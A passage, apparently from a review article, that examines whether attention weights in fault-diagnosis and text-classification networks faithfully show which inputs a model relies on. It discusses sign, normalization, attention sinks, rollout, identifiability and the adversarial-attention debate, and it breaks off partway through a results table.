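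The paper also does not test the network with a sensor removed. Its "ablation" gives each channel its own feature extractor in place of the shared one, and accuracy falls to 96.2 percent. This measures the benefit of sharing the extractor, but both accelerometers stay in use. Training the network on one accelerometer at a time would have shown how much accuracy depends on each.

A random ranking of two sensors would put the expected one first half the time. The drive-end sensor ranked first at every test speed, but this adds little evidence, because a gate that always gave one channel more weight would produce the same order. The reported averages also combine normal and faulty recordings. If the drive-end sensor led by the same margin when the bearings were intact, its closeness to the fault could not explain its higher weight.

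### Feed channels in the Tennessee Eastman Process

A ranking of 52 channels is much less likely to match expectations by luck than a ranking of two. *Enhanced Fault Detection and Cause Identification Using Integrated Attention Mechanism* (Labbaf Khaniki, Golkarieh and colleagues, 2024) describes a network trained to classify half-hour windows of ten time steps from the Tennessee Eastman Process as normal operation or one of 20 faults. The network applies attention to the readings, passes the result through a recurrent network that runs forwards and backwards in time, then applies attention again. Its test accuracy was 97.19 percent, which is probably somewhat optimistic because the researchers used the test data to choose when to stop training.

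In a part of the paper headed "Cause Identification", they plotted the attention weights for each condition and picked out the leading features, but identified them only by number. Two other papers make it possible to look them up. Agarwal, Mireles Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Hierarchical Deep Recurrent Neural Network based Method for Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, list the plant's 52 variables with the measurements first, and *Optimising Kernel-based Multivariate Statistical Process Control* (2025) has them in the same order in its data. Assuming that Labbaf Khaniki and colleagues kept this order and counted from zero, as the presence of a feature 0 implies, the leading features were these:

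| Condition | Feature numbers | Plant variables |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 39, 40 | Percentages of G and H in the product |
| Fault 1 | 0, 3, 43 | A feed (stream 1); A and C feed (stream 4); A feed valve |
| Fault 2 | 9, 27, 33, 46 | Purge rate; percentage of F in the reactor feed; percentage of F in the purge; purge valve |

Fault 1 is a sudden change in the ratio of substance A to substance C in stream 4. The three leading features are the flow of stream 4 and two variables from the separate supply of A, which the control system can adjust to correct the balance. The graph-based method *Root-KGD* ranks the same three variables in its top four, along with the valve on stream 4. A purely statistical method in the same paper did worse, ranking the stripper's steam valve first and giving low scores to both the flow and the valve of stream 4.

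If three of the 52 features were drawn at random, the chance that all three would be in *Root-KGD*'s top four would be about 1 in 5,500. The true chance of a coincidence is higher, since a flow and its valve tend to move together and so may rank together, but luck is still a poor explanation for this match.

The match is better explained by how the network's first attention layer computes its weights than by how the classifier makes its decisions. The layer uses the readings themselves as queries, keys and values, and learns only a scale factor. If it compares channels, the score for two channels is based on the product of their readings, summed over the window. Assuming standardized readings, a channel that the fault pushes far from its normal level can therefore get a large weight even if the later layers ignore it. The ranking for Fault 1 may show which channels the fault disturbed, which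 is useful to know about the plant, without showing which ones the network relied on.

It is also unclear how Labbaf Khaniki and colleagues obtained a single weight for each feature. Their general definition of attention produces a 52 by 52 table comparing channels. But the usual calculation, with the array sizes they give for the network, produces a 10 by 10 table comparing time steps, which could not be used to rank features.

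Fault 2 is a sudden change in the amount of B in stream 4. B takes no part in the reactions and leaves the plant mainly through the purge, a stream of gas released to stop unwanted substances from building up, so the purge rate and purge valve are sensible choices. The two percentages of F, a by-product, are less obvious, because the plant also measures the percentage of B in the same two places, and B would be easier to explain. An engineer could explain the F percentages by noting that a larger purge carries away more F, but Labbaf Khaniki and colleagues don't offer an explanation. Elsewhere in the paper they describe Fault 2 as a sticking condenser valve, which doesn't match the simulator's Fault 2, and the same four features would look like a mistake for that fault.

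In normal operation, the highest-ranked features were the percentages of the two products, G and H. Some feature always ranks first, even when there is no fault to locate, so the change in ranking between conditions is more informative than any single ranking. That change suggests that the weights respond to the state of the plant. The researchers provide plots for faults 3 to 20 but do not discuss them. They also did not remove or alter any channel to check the claim that the highest-ranked features play a "pivotal role" in detection.

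### Engine and transmission weights in army vehicles

*Generative Learning for Simulation of Vehicle Faults* (Kuiper, Lin and colleagues, 2024) forecasts faults in US Army vehicles from 38 sensor channels. The data didn't include breakdowns, so a "fault" here is any diagnostic trouble code, a warning from the vehicle's computer.

The attention weights come from a network that forecasts the sensor readings for the next 30 minutes. A second network uses those forecasts to estimate the future fault signal, and a classifier uses that estimate to predict whether a fault will occur. This system had an area under the ROC curve of 0.950, or 0.978 when the researchers added readings from another generative model. When they used the attention network to forecast the fault signal directly, the area was 0.458, slightly worse than guessing.

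Kuiper and colleagues averaged the attention weights separately for periods with and without a fault. The engine's weight was 0.480 without a fault and 0.515 with one, while the transmission's fell from 0.520 to 0.485. The two weights sum to one, so this is a single shift of 0.035. They call the result logical because an engine is more complicated and has many parts that can fail. But that would explain a high engine weight at any time, and the transmission had the larger weight when there was no fault. A shift toward the transmission would have been just as easy to explain, for example by the strain of heavy loads on the gears.

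The weights indicate which sensors the network used to forecast sensor readings, which is a different task from detecting a fault. If trouble codes tend to appear during a particular kind of driving, the driving alone could change the weights. The researchers also trained a new attention network for every forecast, so the two averages come from different sets of trained networks. They report no measure of spread, so it is impossible to tell whether 0.035 exceeds the usual variation between training runs.

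Separating the trouble codes by subsystem would have been a more direct check. If the weights locate faults, the engine's weight should rise for engine codes and the transmission's for transmission codes. Kuiper and colleagues combined all the codes, and they too removed no sensors.

### What agreement with an engineer can show

A match with expectations supports a claim of faithfulness only if a match is more likely when the ranking is faithful than when it isn't. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

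$$\frac{P(\text{faithful} \mid \text{match})}{P(\text{unfaithful} \mid \text{match})} = \frac{P(\text{faithful})}{P(\text{unfaithful})} \times \frac{P(\text{match} \mid \text{faithful})}{P(\text{match} \mid \text{unfaithful})}$$

For the pump, if a faithful ranking would always put the drive-end sensor first and an unfaithful one would do so half the time, the last fraction is 2. Someone who began with even odds should then think it two-thirds likely that the ranking is faithful. This estimate is generous, because an unfaithful ranking that simply followed the stronger vibration would match more than half the time, and a faithful one might not match at all if the network had learned to use the other sensor. In the Tennessee Eastman case, a random ranking would match only 1 time in 5,500, but a ranking of the channels that the fault disturbed most might match nearly as often as a faithful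 one, which would make the fraction close to 1.

Explaining a ranking after seeing it makes the evidence weaker still, because almost any result can then count as a match. For the inner raceway, Kim and colleagues attributed the drive-end sensor's lead to stronger fault frequencies. When the outer raceway showed no such difference, they pointed out that the drive-end channel had fewer irrelevant frequencies. Both explanations may be correct, but it is hard to think of a spectrum that would have counted against the ranking. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) compare visual inspection of such results to a Rorschach test, in which researchers find their own biases confirmed, and warn that it encourages cherry-picking, even when nobody intends it. Such agreement shows only that a ranking is plausible in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense.

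Reporting every case would leave less room for choosing favorable ones. *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling* (2026) examines the attention weights of one simulated accident in detail, but gives an interval estimated from 42 accidents for each general claim, because plots of a single case are easy to over-interpret. Comparing the results with those of an untrained network would show how much of the agreement with engineering knowledge comes from the data and the network's design alone. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends this comparison for explanation methods in general, because many produce plausible results even for networks with random weights. Its title refers to a brain-scanning experiment in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead fish.

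Psychology and the social sciences responded to similar problems partly with pre-registration, recording a prediction and the planned analysis before seeing the results. For the pump, researchers could have predicted that the larger weight would move to whichever end of the shaft had the damaged bearing. If they had chosen that end at random in five separate experiments, a random ranking would have had a 1 in 32 chance of being right every time, as would a ranking that always favored the same sensor. For the chemical plant, researchers could have listed the expected channels for each of the 15 faults with a known cause and counted the matches, much as Ammar Khodja and colleagues scored learned connections against known ones.

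Success in such a test would be good evidence that the weights help to locate faults, which may be all that a maintenance team needs. It wouldn't establish what the model relies on, because weights that follow the most disturbed sensor would also pass. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that claims about a model's inner workings should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A sensor ranking should therefore yield a prediction about the model's behavior, for instance that replacing the drive-end signal with uninformative data will reduce accuracy more than replacing the second accelerometer's signal. If the opposite happened, the weights of 0.64 and 0.36 would misrank the sensors' importance to the model, even if they looked sensible to an engineer.

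## Why a large weight need not mean a large contribution

An attention layer multiplies each channel's weight by that channel's value vector. The network learns the two separately, so a channel can receive most of the attention and still have little effect on the output.

Suppose a network with one attention layer computes a score for Fault 4 from two channels, the reactor temperature and the cooling valve position. The temperature is already back at its setpoint, but the valve is still unusually open.

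| Channel | Attention weight | What its value vector adds to the score at full weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor temperature | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| Cooling valve | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.30 |

The temperature has more than twice the valve's weight, but the valve supplies about four-fifths of the total score of 0.37. In general, if the network gets its fault score *F* by taking the dot product of the attention output *o* with a learned vector *w*, then

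$$F = w \cdot o = \sum_j \alpha_j c_j, \qquad c_j = w \cdot v_j$$

Here $c_j$ is the score the network would give if channel *j* had all the weight. A plot of attention weights shows the $\alpha_j$ but not the $c_j$.

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, mathematically analyze a network of this form, with one attention layer with several heads and a linear output applied to the classification token. A token's contribution is the average of $\alpha_j c_j$ over the heads. When the network classified the sentiment of one example review, "popular" was the most important word by both average and maximum attention weight, but none of the gradient-based or perturbation-based methods they compared ranked it first.

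Channel gates have a similar problem, because later layers can amplify a channel that the gate has reduced. In the pump network of Kim and colleagues, the two accelerometers have gate weights of 0.64 and 0.36, but the second would contribute more than the first if later layers responded to it more than about 1.8 times as strongly.

### Weights have no sign

Attention weights are never negative, but $c_j$ can be. If the temperature's $c_j$ were −0.1, the channel with the largest weight would be evidence against a fault. A network that distinguishes several faults has a separate vector *w* for each, so the same channel can support one diagnosis and count against another. An unusually open reactor cooling valve could raise the score for Fault 4 and lower the score for Fault 5, which affects the condenser's cooling water, even though the valve's attention weight would be the same for both.

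Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, tested how often the token with the largest weight supports the prediction in models that process text and images. They removed or blanked out that token, which should make the model less confident if the token supported the prediction. Confidence instead rose in 31 percent of cases for Yelp reviews, 28 percent for news articles and 40 percent for questions about images. When they multiplied each weight by its gradient, which can be positive or negative, these figures fell to 2, 3 and 6 percent.

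The missing sign explains only part of the difference. Multiplying the weights by the absolute value of the gradient still leaves every score non-negative, yet it reduced the figures to 15, 7 and 25 percent. The raw weights were therefore often misleading about which token mattered, in addition to lacking the direction of a token's effect.

### Weights are shares of a fixed total

Because attention weights sum to one, removing a channel gives its share to the others. In the two-channel example, without the temperature the valve has all the weight and the fault score rises from 0.37 to 1.00, even though the temperature's own contribution was positive. If the other channels' scores and value vectors stay the same, removing channel *j* lowers the fault score by

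$$F - F_{\text{without } j} = \frac{\alpha_j}{1-\alpha_j}\,(c_j - F)$$

The removal effect is −0.63 for the temperature and 0.27 for the valve. The temperature has the larger effect mainly because it takes weight away from the valve. With only two channels, the size of the removal effect is always proportional to the weight, so the weights rank the channels correctly by size of effect but do not show whether each effect is positive or negative.

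This no longer holds with three channels. If the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the $c_j$ values are 0.4, 1.0 and −0.5, the fault score is 0.4. Removing the first channel, which has half the attention, and rescaling the remaining weights to sum to 1 leaves the score at 0.4. Removing either of the other channels in the same way changes it by more than 0.2.

Redistribution of attention weight may also explain some of the increases in confidence that Liu, Li and colleagues observed. One of their three ways of removing a token shortens the input, so the remaining tokens share its weight.

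Adding a channel lowers the weights of all the others, whether or not the new channel is useful. If the new channel has a weight of 0.2, every other weight is multiplied by 0.8. The existing channels keep their order, but their weights are no longer comparable with those from the smaller network. An equal share is 0.2 with five channels and about 0.02 with 52, so a weight of 0.1 is low in the first network and high in the second.

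Duplicate channels can also change the ranking of sensors. Suppose flow has a weight of 0.40, temperature 0.35 and pressure 0.25, and we add an exact copy of the flow channel. Without retraining, each flow channel gets 0.29, temperature 0.25 and pressure 0.18. Flow's combined weight rises to 0.57, although the copy adds no information. Retraining could restore the original output by giving each flow channel 0.20, which is below both temperature and pressure. Anyone who ranked individual channels would then conclude that flow mattered least, even though the network used it exactly as before. Plants often have near-duplicates, such as the separator level and its drain valve in the Tennessee Eastman data.

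### Multiplying the weight by the length of the value vector

One partial repair is to include the size of the value vector. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write the output of an attention head for token *i* as a sum of weighted vectors and use the length of each one as its importance:

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad \text{importance of } j \text{ for } i = \lVert \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j) \rVert$$

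Here $f(x_j)$ is token *j*'s value vector after the layer's output matrix has transformed it. They applied this norm-based analysis to BERT, a Transformer language model with 144 attention heads, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. BERT gives large weights to a marker that separates two paragraphs, but the marker's vectors are short where its weights are large (the rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69), so the marker contributed little. In a German-to-English translation model, norm-based analysis also matched words with their translations more accurately than the weights did.

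For ordinary words, the correction usually matters less. The rank correlation between weight and length was only −0.06, and lengths typically varied by about 22 percent around a head's average. Variation of that size could reverse the order of two tokens with similar weights, but not of tokens with weights of 0.5 and 0.1. Lengths varied much more in some heads, and in the most variable one the longest vector was about 13 times as long as the shortest. An author would have to measure, for each network, whether sensor channels behave more like ordinary words or like the separator marker.

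Length also leaves out direction. Suppose the temperature's value vector is (3.0, 0.1), the valve's is (0.0, 1.0), and the fault score uses only the second entry. The contributions are again 0.07 and 0.30, but the weighted lengths are 2.10 and 0.30. Norm-based analysis would therefore rank the temperature even further above the valve, although the valve contributes more. Lengths also have no sign. In the tests by Liu, Li and colleagues, raw attention and attention multiplied by length were the two worst methods. If the fault score is a linear function of the attention output, the signed product $\alpha_j c_j$ accounts for both direction and sign.

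Even this product depends on an arbitrary choice. Suppose every $c_j$ in the two-channel example increases by 2 and the network subtracts 2 from its final score. The output stays the same for every input because the weights always sum to one. But the contributions become 0.7 × 2.1 = 1.47 for the temperature and 0.3 × 3.0 = 0.90 for the valve, so the ranking reverses. Norm-based analysis has the same weakness because its $f(x_j)$ includes any constant that the layer adds to every value vector. The removal effect does not change because it depends only on differences between $c_j$ and *F*.

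### Attention that gathers on one channel

Softmax attention weights must sum to one, even when no channel contains useful information. Language models often put the excess attention on a few tokens, called attention sinks. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, describes a version of the softmax that adds one to the denominator, so the weights can sum to less than one. This change reduced the first token's share of attention from 65 percent to 3.3 percent, which suggests that much of the concentration came from requiring the weights to sum to one.

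Something similar can happen with sensors. Lee and Clark (2026), in *Dynamic Relational Priming Improves Transformer in Multivariate Time Series*, plotted the attention between channels in a model that forecasts solar power data. Nearly every channel gave most of its attention to the same channel, which would rank first by column average. They suggest that the model had learned an easy solution, and warn that relying on one channel could create a single point of failure. When they changed the network so that it adjusts each channel's key and value for every pair of channels, the channels mostly attended to themselves and the forecast error fell by 3.8 percent. Lee and Clark describe their explanation as speculative and the evidence from attention maps as correlational.

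The concentration of attention on one channel does not establish that the model relied on that channel's readings. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026), which studies image models, distinguishes two mechanisms that produce the same vertical stripe in an attention map. If the favored token's value vector is close to zero, attending to it adds almost nothing. If the vector is larger, every token receives the same additional signal. For solar power, the first case would mean that the channel served mainly as a place to put unneeded attention, while the signal in the second could be the daily cycle that all the channels share. The length of the value vector helps distinguish these cases, and changing the vector tests the answer directly.

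The value is usually small in language models, but a researcher can't assume the same of a sensor network. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces GPT-2's sinks to several components, but finds that models lacking any one of them still develop sinks. In GPT-2, attention gathers on early positions regardless of the words there. If a sensor network encodes the position of each channel, the channel that receives the most attention could similarly be whichever comes first in the table. Reordering the columns and retraining the network several times would test this.

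A channel with a value of zero can still affect the output. If its weight is 0.9, the other channels share the remaining 0.1, so removing it would make their contributions ten times as large. This would change the output considerably even if the removed channel contained no information about the fault.

Attention between channels can also change with the data. *T1* (2026) describes a model that fills in missing readings and ties each attention head to a particular kind of feature. When the researchers hid parts of one of seven variables, many heads shifted attention from that variable to the others. Comparing weights across windows would therefore show whether a channel ranks first always or only under certain conditions, but a change in weight would still not show the size or direction of the channel's contribution.

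### Skip connections and earlier layers

Skip connections let a channel's information bypass attention entirely. With a skip connection, a layer's output for token *i* is $x_i + \sum_j A_{ij} f(x_j)$. If the classifier averages all *N* tokens after one such layer, it receives

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} x_j + \sum_j s_j\, f(x_j)$$

Only the second sum contains attention weights, in the form of the column averages $s_j$ that authors use to rank channels. A channel that receives no attention from any token still reaches the classifier through the first sum, and the classifier could rely on it heavily.

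The corresponding correction to norm-based analysis, described in *GlobEnc* (2022), adds $x_i$ to the vector that token *i* contributes to itself. Kobayashi and colleagues made this correction in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) and also accounted for normalization, which rescales each token. They estimated what proportion of a token's updated content came from other tokens. The estimate was 84 to 97 percent when they considered attention alone, and 48 to 49 percent when they combined the weights with an equal share for the skip connection. When they included vector lengths, skip connections and normalization, the average was only about 16 to 19 percent. An attention map of one layer can therefore greatly exaggerate how much content the tokens exchange.

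However, small exchanges accumulate over many layers. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) used gradients to estimate how much each of BERT's tokens still depended on the word at its own position. The median share was 30.6 percent after the first layer, 14.4 percent after the sixth and 10.7 percent after the last. The first-layer figure implies much more mixing than Kobayashi and colleagues found in a single layer, partly because the two methods measure different things. Kobayashi and colleagues compared the lengths of vectors, while the gradient method adds up a token's sensitivity to every word in the input.

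In the last layer, a linear transformation followed by a search for the closest match could still recover the original word for 93 percent of tokens. But for 30 percent of tokens in the last two layers, some other word had a larger influence than the original one. Similarly, a sensor token labeled "pressure" may still be recognizable as pressure while most of its content comes from other channels.

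### A study of rollout in networks with up to 20 layers

Attention rollout is meant to correct for this mixing. It multiplies the layers' attention matrices, giving attention and the skip connection equal weight in each layer. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* examines what happens to rollout's rankings in deep networks that estimate a person's age from 72 variables, mostly blood measurements such as glucose, albumin and cholesterol. The networks have one token per variable, like a Transformer with one token per sensor, but each variable is a single number rather than a recording over time.

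The researchers trained networks with 3 to 20 attention layers on data from 12,744 people, using three seeds for each depth. Depth made little difference to accuracy. Every version explained about 69 percent of the variation in age, with an average error of about six years. They then averaged the rollout matrix over the test set and ranked the variables by their column sums.

The study's main theorem concerns how similar the rows of the rollout matrix *R* are. Each row shows how rollout divides one final token among the *d* input variables. The Dobrushin coefficient measures the largest difference between any two rows:

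$$\kappa(R) = \frac{1}{2}\max_{i,k}\sum_{j=1}^{d} |R_{ij} - R_{kj}|$$

It is 1 if two rows have no variables in common and 0 if all the rows are identical. Let $v_j$ be the average of column *j*. The theorem states that

$$\kappa(R) \;\le\; \max_i \sum_{j=1}^{d} |R_{ij} - v_j| \;\le\; \frac{2(d-1)}{d}\,\kappa(R)$$

When the coefficient is small, every row is close to the same list of column averages. It then hardly matters whether an author ranks the variables by those averages or by one token's row, whereas for a single layer this choice could reverse the ranking.

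The coefficient fell from 0.17 with 3 layers to 0.047 with 5, 0.00076 with 11 and 0.0000015 with 20. Much of this fall follows from the rollout formula. If all the tokens in a layer had the same attention weights, the formula would halve the coefficient at each layer, giving 0.125 after 3 layers and 0.00000095 after 20. The measured values are within a factor of two of the calculated ones at every depth. The researchers measured the coefficient only in trained networks, but an untrained network with nearly equal attention weights should show a similar fall.

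Rollout gives skip connections and attention equal weight, which may also exaggerate the effect. If each layer instead kept 82 percent of a token's content, in line with what Kobayashi and colleagues found in language models, the same calculation would give about 0.02 after 20 layers. The near-identical rows therefore come from rollout's approximation, and the network's actual tokens may not be nearly identical.

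Training did change the list of column averages. The absolute differences between each list and equal shares added up to 0.13 to 0.16 for trained networks and about 0.018 for untrained ones. The trained lists were still fairly flat, since a total of 0.15 means that the 72 variables differed from an equal share by only about 15 percent on average. Rankings based on such small differences can easily change between training runs, and the rank correlation between seeds was about 0.65 to 0.80. Rankings from a gradient-based method agreed more closely across seeds.

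On average, the rollout and gradient-based rankings shared between 50 and 78 percent of their six highest-ranked variables, depending on depth, when chance would give about 8 percent. But over all 72 variables, their rank correlation was close to zero. An engineer with a similar result for sensors might reasonably use the rollout ranking to choose a few channels to examine first, but not to decide which ones to discard. On artificial data with 18 variables, generated by ChatGPT, the correlation was instead moderate and positive at several depths.

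The gradient-based scores may themselves be wrong, so the disagreement doesn't establish which ranking is less faithful. The researchers did not test this by removing variables, and they describe rollout as a diagnostic of how attention spreads, not as an explanation of the prediction.

### When different weights give the same output

Attention weights would be a poor explanation if many other weights could have produced the same result. Suppose an author changes each weight $\alpha_j$ by an amount $\delta_j$. The attention output stays the same, and the weights still sum to one, if

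$$\sum_j \delta_j v_j = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_j \delta_j = 0$$

Brunner and colleagues combine these conditions by appending a 1 to every value vector. Nonzero changes satisfy both conditions only if the extended vectors are linearly dependent, meaning that some weighted combination of them, with coefficients not all zero, equals zero. Softmax weights are always positive, so a small enough change of this kind won't make any of them negative.

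With *n* tokens and value vectors of $d_v$ entries, there are at least $n - d_v - 1$ independent ways to change the weights without changing the attention output, whenever this number is positive. BERT's value vectors have 64 entries per head, so a text of 128 tokens has at least 63. A network with 14 sensor tokens and heads of the same width normally has none, so its attention output determines the weights uniquely. The number depends on the width of each head, not of the whole network. With 52 channels, heads of width 64 would normally give unique weights, but heads of width 16 would leave at least 35 ways to change them. The blood-measurement networks have 72 tokens and heads of width 16, so their weights are not unique by this test.

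Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, point out that this count can overstate the problem because it includes every possible set of weights, while a network can use only those its queries and keys can produce. They also tried designs with shorter keys or wider value vectors, which make the weights closer to unique, and found no loss of performance across ten text data sets. A designer of a sensor network with many channels could make the same changes.

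Sensors with nearly identical value vectors are a practical exception for small networks. If two sensors' value vectors differ by a length of only 0.01, moving a weight of 0.2 from one sensor to the other changes the attention output by 0.002. The weights are still mathematically unique, but the change in output is probably too small to affect the diagnosis, and moving that much weight could easily reverse the ranking of the two sensors.

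Brunner and colleagues propose removing the part of the weights that has no effect on the output, and call the rest effective attention. In BERT, this removed the peak of attention on the separator marker in the middle layers. It would leave the weights of most 14-sensor networks unchanged, and where it does change them, some can become negative. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, modify the method so that the weights still sum to one. These weights can also be negative, although Naim and Asher argue that they cannot. For three tokens with one-entry value vectors of 0, 1 and 2 and weights of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, their method gives about 0.76, 0.33 and −0.09. Both sets of weights produce an output of 0.15, but the second and third tokens, whose original weights were equal, now have very different ones.

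Fixing only the fault score leaves the weights much freer to vary than fixing the full attention output. With 14 sensors, the weights must satisfy two conditions, a constant score and a sum of one, so they can change in at least 12 independent ways. If three sensors have $c_j$ values of 0, 1 and 2, weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give a score of 1.0. Weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 give the same score, but the second sensor now has the smallest weight instead of the largest.

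This freedom may simply reflect redundant evidence. In Naim and Asher's example, any one of several passages is enough to classify a movie review as favorable. A fault that disturbs many sensors could provide similarly redundant evidence. Alternative weights that work for one window may also fail for the next, where the $c_j$ values are different. To replace the original weights, a network would need a rule that produces suitable alternatives for every window. The algebra does not show whether training can find such a rule, so researchers have tested alternative weights experimentally.

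## Controlled experiments on attention outside fault detection

Researchers first tested alternative attention weights on models that classify text. Three papers from 2019 defined a dispute that continues today. All three used networks in which an encoder turns each word into a vector, an attention layer weights the vectors, and a classifier takes the weighted sum as input.

### Agreement with other importance scores

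Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction. Their main encoder was a recurrent network that read the text in both directions, so each word's vector could include information from every other word.

For each text, they compared the attention weights with a gradient-based score and with a leave-one-out score, the change in output after deleting the word. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ:

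$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in opposite orders}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

With the recurrent encoder, the average τ between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across tasks and classes. Jain and Wallace also tried a much simpler "averaging" encoder, which processes each word separately, and the averages then ranged from 0.48 to 0.84. For sentences from movie reviews, τ was about 0.4 with the recurrent encoder and 0.69 with the averaging encoder. Attention and gradients therefore put about 70 percent of word pairs in the same order with the recurrent encoder and 85 percent with the averaging encoder.

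This is probably because a recurrent encoder mixes information from the words before attention weights them. A large weight on "waste" therefore applies to a vector that may represent much of the sentence. The simple encoder was about as accurate as the recurrent one at classifying texts, but much worse at answering questions about them.

Long texts contain many unimportant words whose ranking is close to arbitrary, which could lower τ even if attention ranked the important words correctly. Jain and Wallace acknowledged this but doubted that it explained their results. The same noise should have affected the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores, yet on average those two agreed with each other considerably better than either did with attention. Jain and Wallace did not treat either measure as the truth, and they left open whether attention agrees with both measures about the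 few most important words.

### Shuffled and adversarial weights

Jain and Wallace tested whether different attention weights would change a model's prediction. They kept the encoder's vectors fixed and shuffled each text's weights 100 times. For many texts, the median change in output was small even when one word had originally received a large share of the attention. In one negative movie review, "waste" had the largest weight, but shuffling the weights typically changed the predicted probability by only 0.006.

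They then searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference between two sets of weights with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\text{JSD}(\alpha, \alpha') = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \alpha_i \ln\frac{\alpha_i}{m_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \alpha'_i \ln\frac{\alpha'_i}{m_i}, \qquad m_i = \frac{\alpha_i + \alpha'_i}{2}$$

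The Jensen-Shannon divergence between two sets of attention weights is 0 if they are identical and about 0.69 if they fall on entirely different words. Changing the weights on two words from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.1 and 0.9 gives a divergence of 0.37. The search often found weights whose divergence from the originals was close to the maximum. For the negative review, it moved most of the attention from "waste" to "was", and the prediction stayed at 0.01.

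Detecting diabetes from hospital discharge summaries was an exception. When the model had found evidence of the disease, changing the attention weights changed its output considerably. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in these summaries are highly reliable signs of diabetes, so a model that attends elsewhere misses them.

### Removing weights until the decision changes

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, held attention to a lower standard. They tested only whether the weights correctly ranked the vectors entering the final attention layer by importance, ignoring what the encoder had done to the words. They removed a vector by setting its weight to zero and rescaling the other weights to sum to one. They tested 24 models that sorted texts into five or ten classes, with attention over either words or sentences.

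Removing the vector with the largest weight nearly always changed the output more than removing a random one, and the exceptions were mostly near-ties. But the difference in effect was often negligible, even when the two weights differed by 0.4. In the recurrent models with attention over sentences, the predicted class stayed the same after either removal in 84 to 90 percent of texts. Serrano and Smith suggest that several sentences often contain enough evidence for the same decision.

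They next removed vectors in order of importance until the predicted class changed, which should take few removals if the ranking is good. They compared four orders: random, by attention weight, by the gradient of the output with respect to each weight, and by the product of weight and gradient. In a network with a linear output, this gradient is the $c_j$ of the previous section, so the product is the signed contribution $\alpha_j c_j$.

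The attention order usually needed fewer removals to change a model's decision than a random order, but more than either order that used gradients. In each of the 16 models with an encoder, the number of texts in which the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order was at least 1.6 times the number in which it needed more. In some models with attention over words, the decision did not change until most of the words had been removed.

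However, the gradient order was worse than attention at finding the single most important vector in 14 of the 24 models, where removing its top choice changed fewer decisions than removing the vector with the largest attention weight. The product of weight and gradient did better than attention in all 24. Raw attention might therefore serve an engineer who needs only the most important sensor better than one who needs a full ranking, although the product would be better for both.

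The encoder also affected these results. In models without one, decisions changed after far fewer vectors were removed, and attention ranked the vectors about as well as gradients did, or better. Leaving out the recurrent encoder lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 6.4 percentage points.

### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the low correlations but disputed the conclusion Jain and Wallace drew from the adversarial weights. A network computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the model, but Jain and Wallace chose new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained network would produce them. An average movie review has 179 words, so many combinations of their vectors give the same single number. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation is not false just because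 a second one exists.

"Attention is not not Explanation" proposed four tests, using recurrent networks and six of the classification tasks from "Attention is not Explanation". One test trained networks whose attention weights were always equal. This barely reduced performance on two news classification tasks, so the paper dropped both, commenting that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". The result shows only that networks can do these tasks nearly as well without learned weights. A model trained with attention may still depend on the weights it has learned.

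Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight networks that differed only in their random seed. The attention weights were similar across seeds for sentences from movie reviews. For patients without diabetes, changing the seed alone varied the weights so much that the large differences Jain and Wallace found looked less remarkable.

To find out whether one network could produce alternative weights for every text, they trained an adversary *a* to imitate the predictions of a base model *b* while attending to different words:

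$$\mathcal{L} = \text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\Vert\, \alpha_b)$$

TVD (total variation distance) measures the difference between the two predictions, and KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures the difference between the two sets of weights. With a larger λ, training favors larger changes to the adversary's weights. On all four remaining tasks, adversaries with an average divergence above 0.4 performed about as well as the base model.

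Wiegreffe and Pinter stress that this is less extreme than what Jain and Wallace found for individual texts. But in their full results, one adversary for movie reviews reached a divergence of 0.615, close to the maximum, with an F1 score of 0.905, compared with 0.902 for the base model. (F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of cases found, and 1 is perfect.) Training can therefore find a general rule that produces very different weights with the same performance, at least when it is designed to look for one. Diabetes was again harder. At a divergence of 0.646, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.690, slightly below the score with equal weights.

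In the remaining test, Wiegreffe and Pinter transferred attention weights to a simpler network that processes each word independently of its neighbors. The table gives F1 scores for each source of weights, with the recurrent network's own scores for comparison.

| Network and source of its weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Sentences from reviews | Full reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, learned | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
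| Recurrent, equal | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Simple, equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
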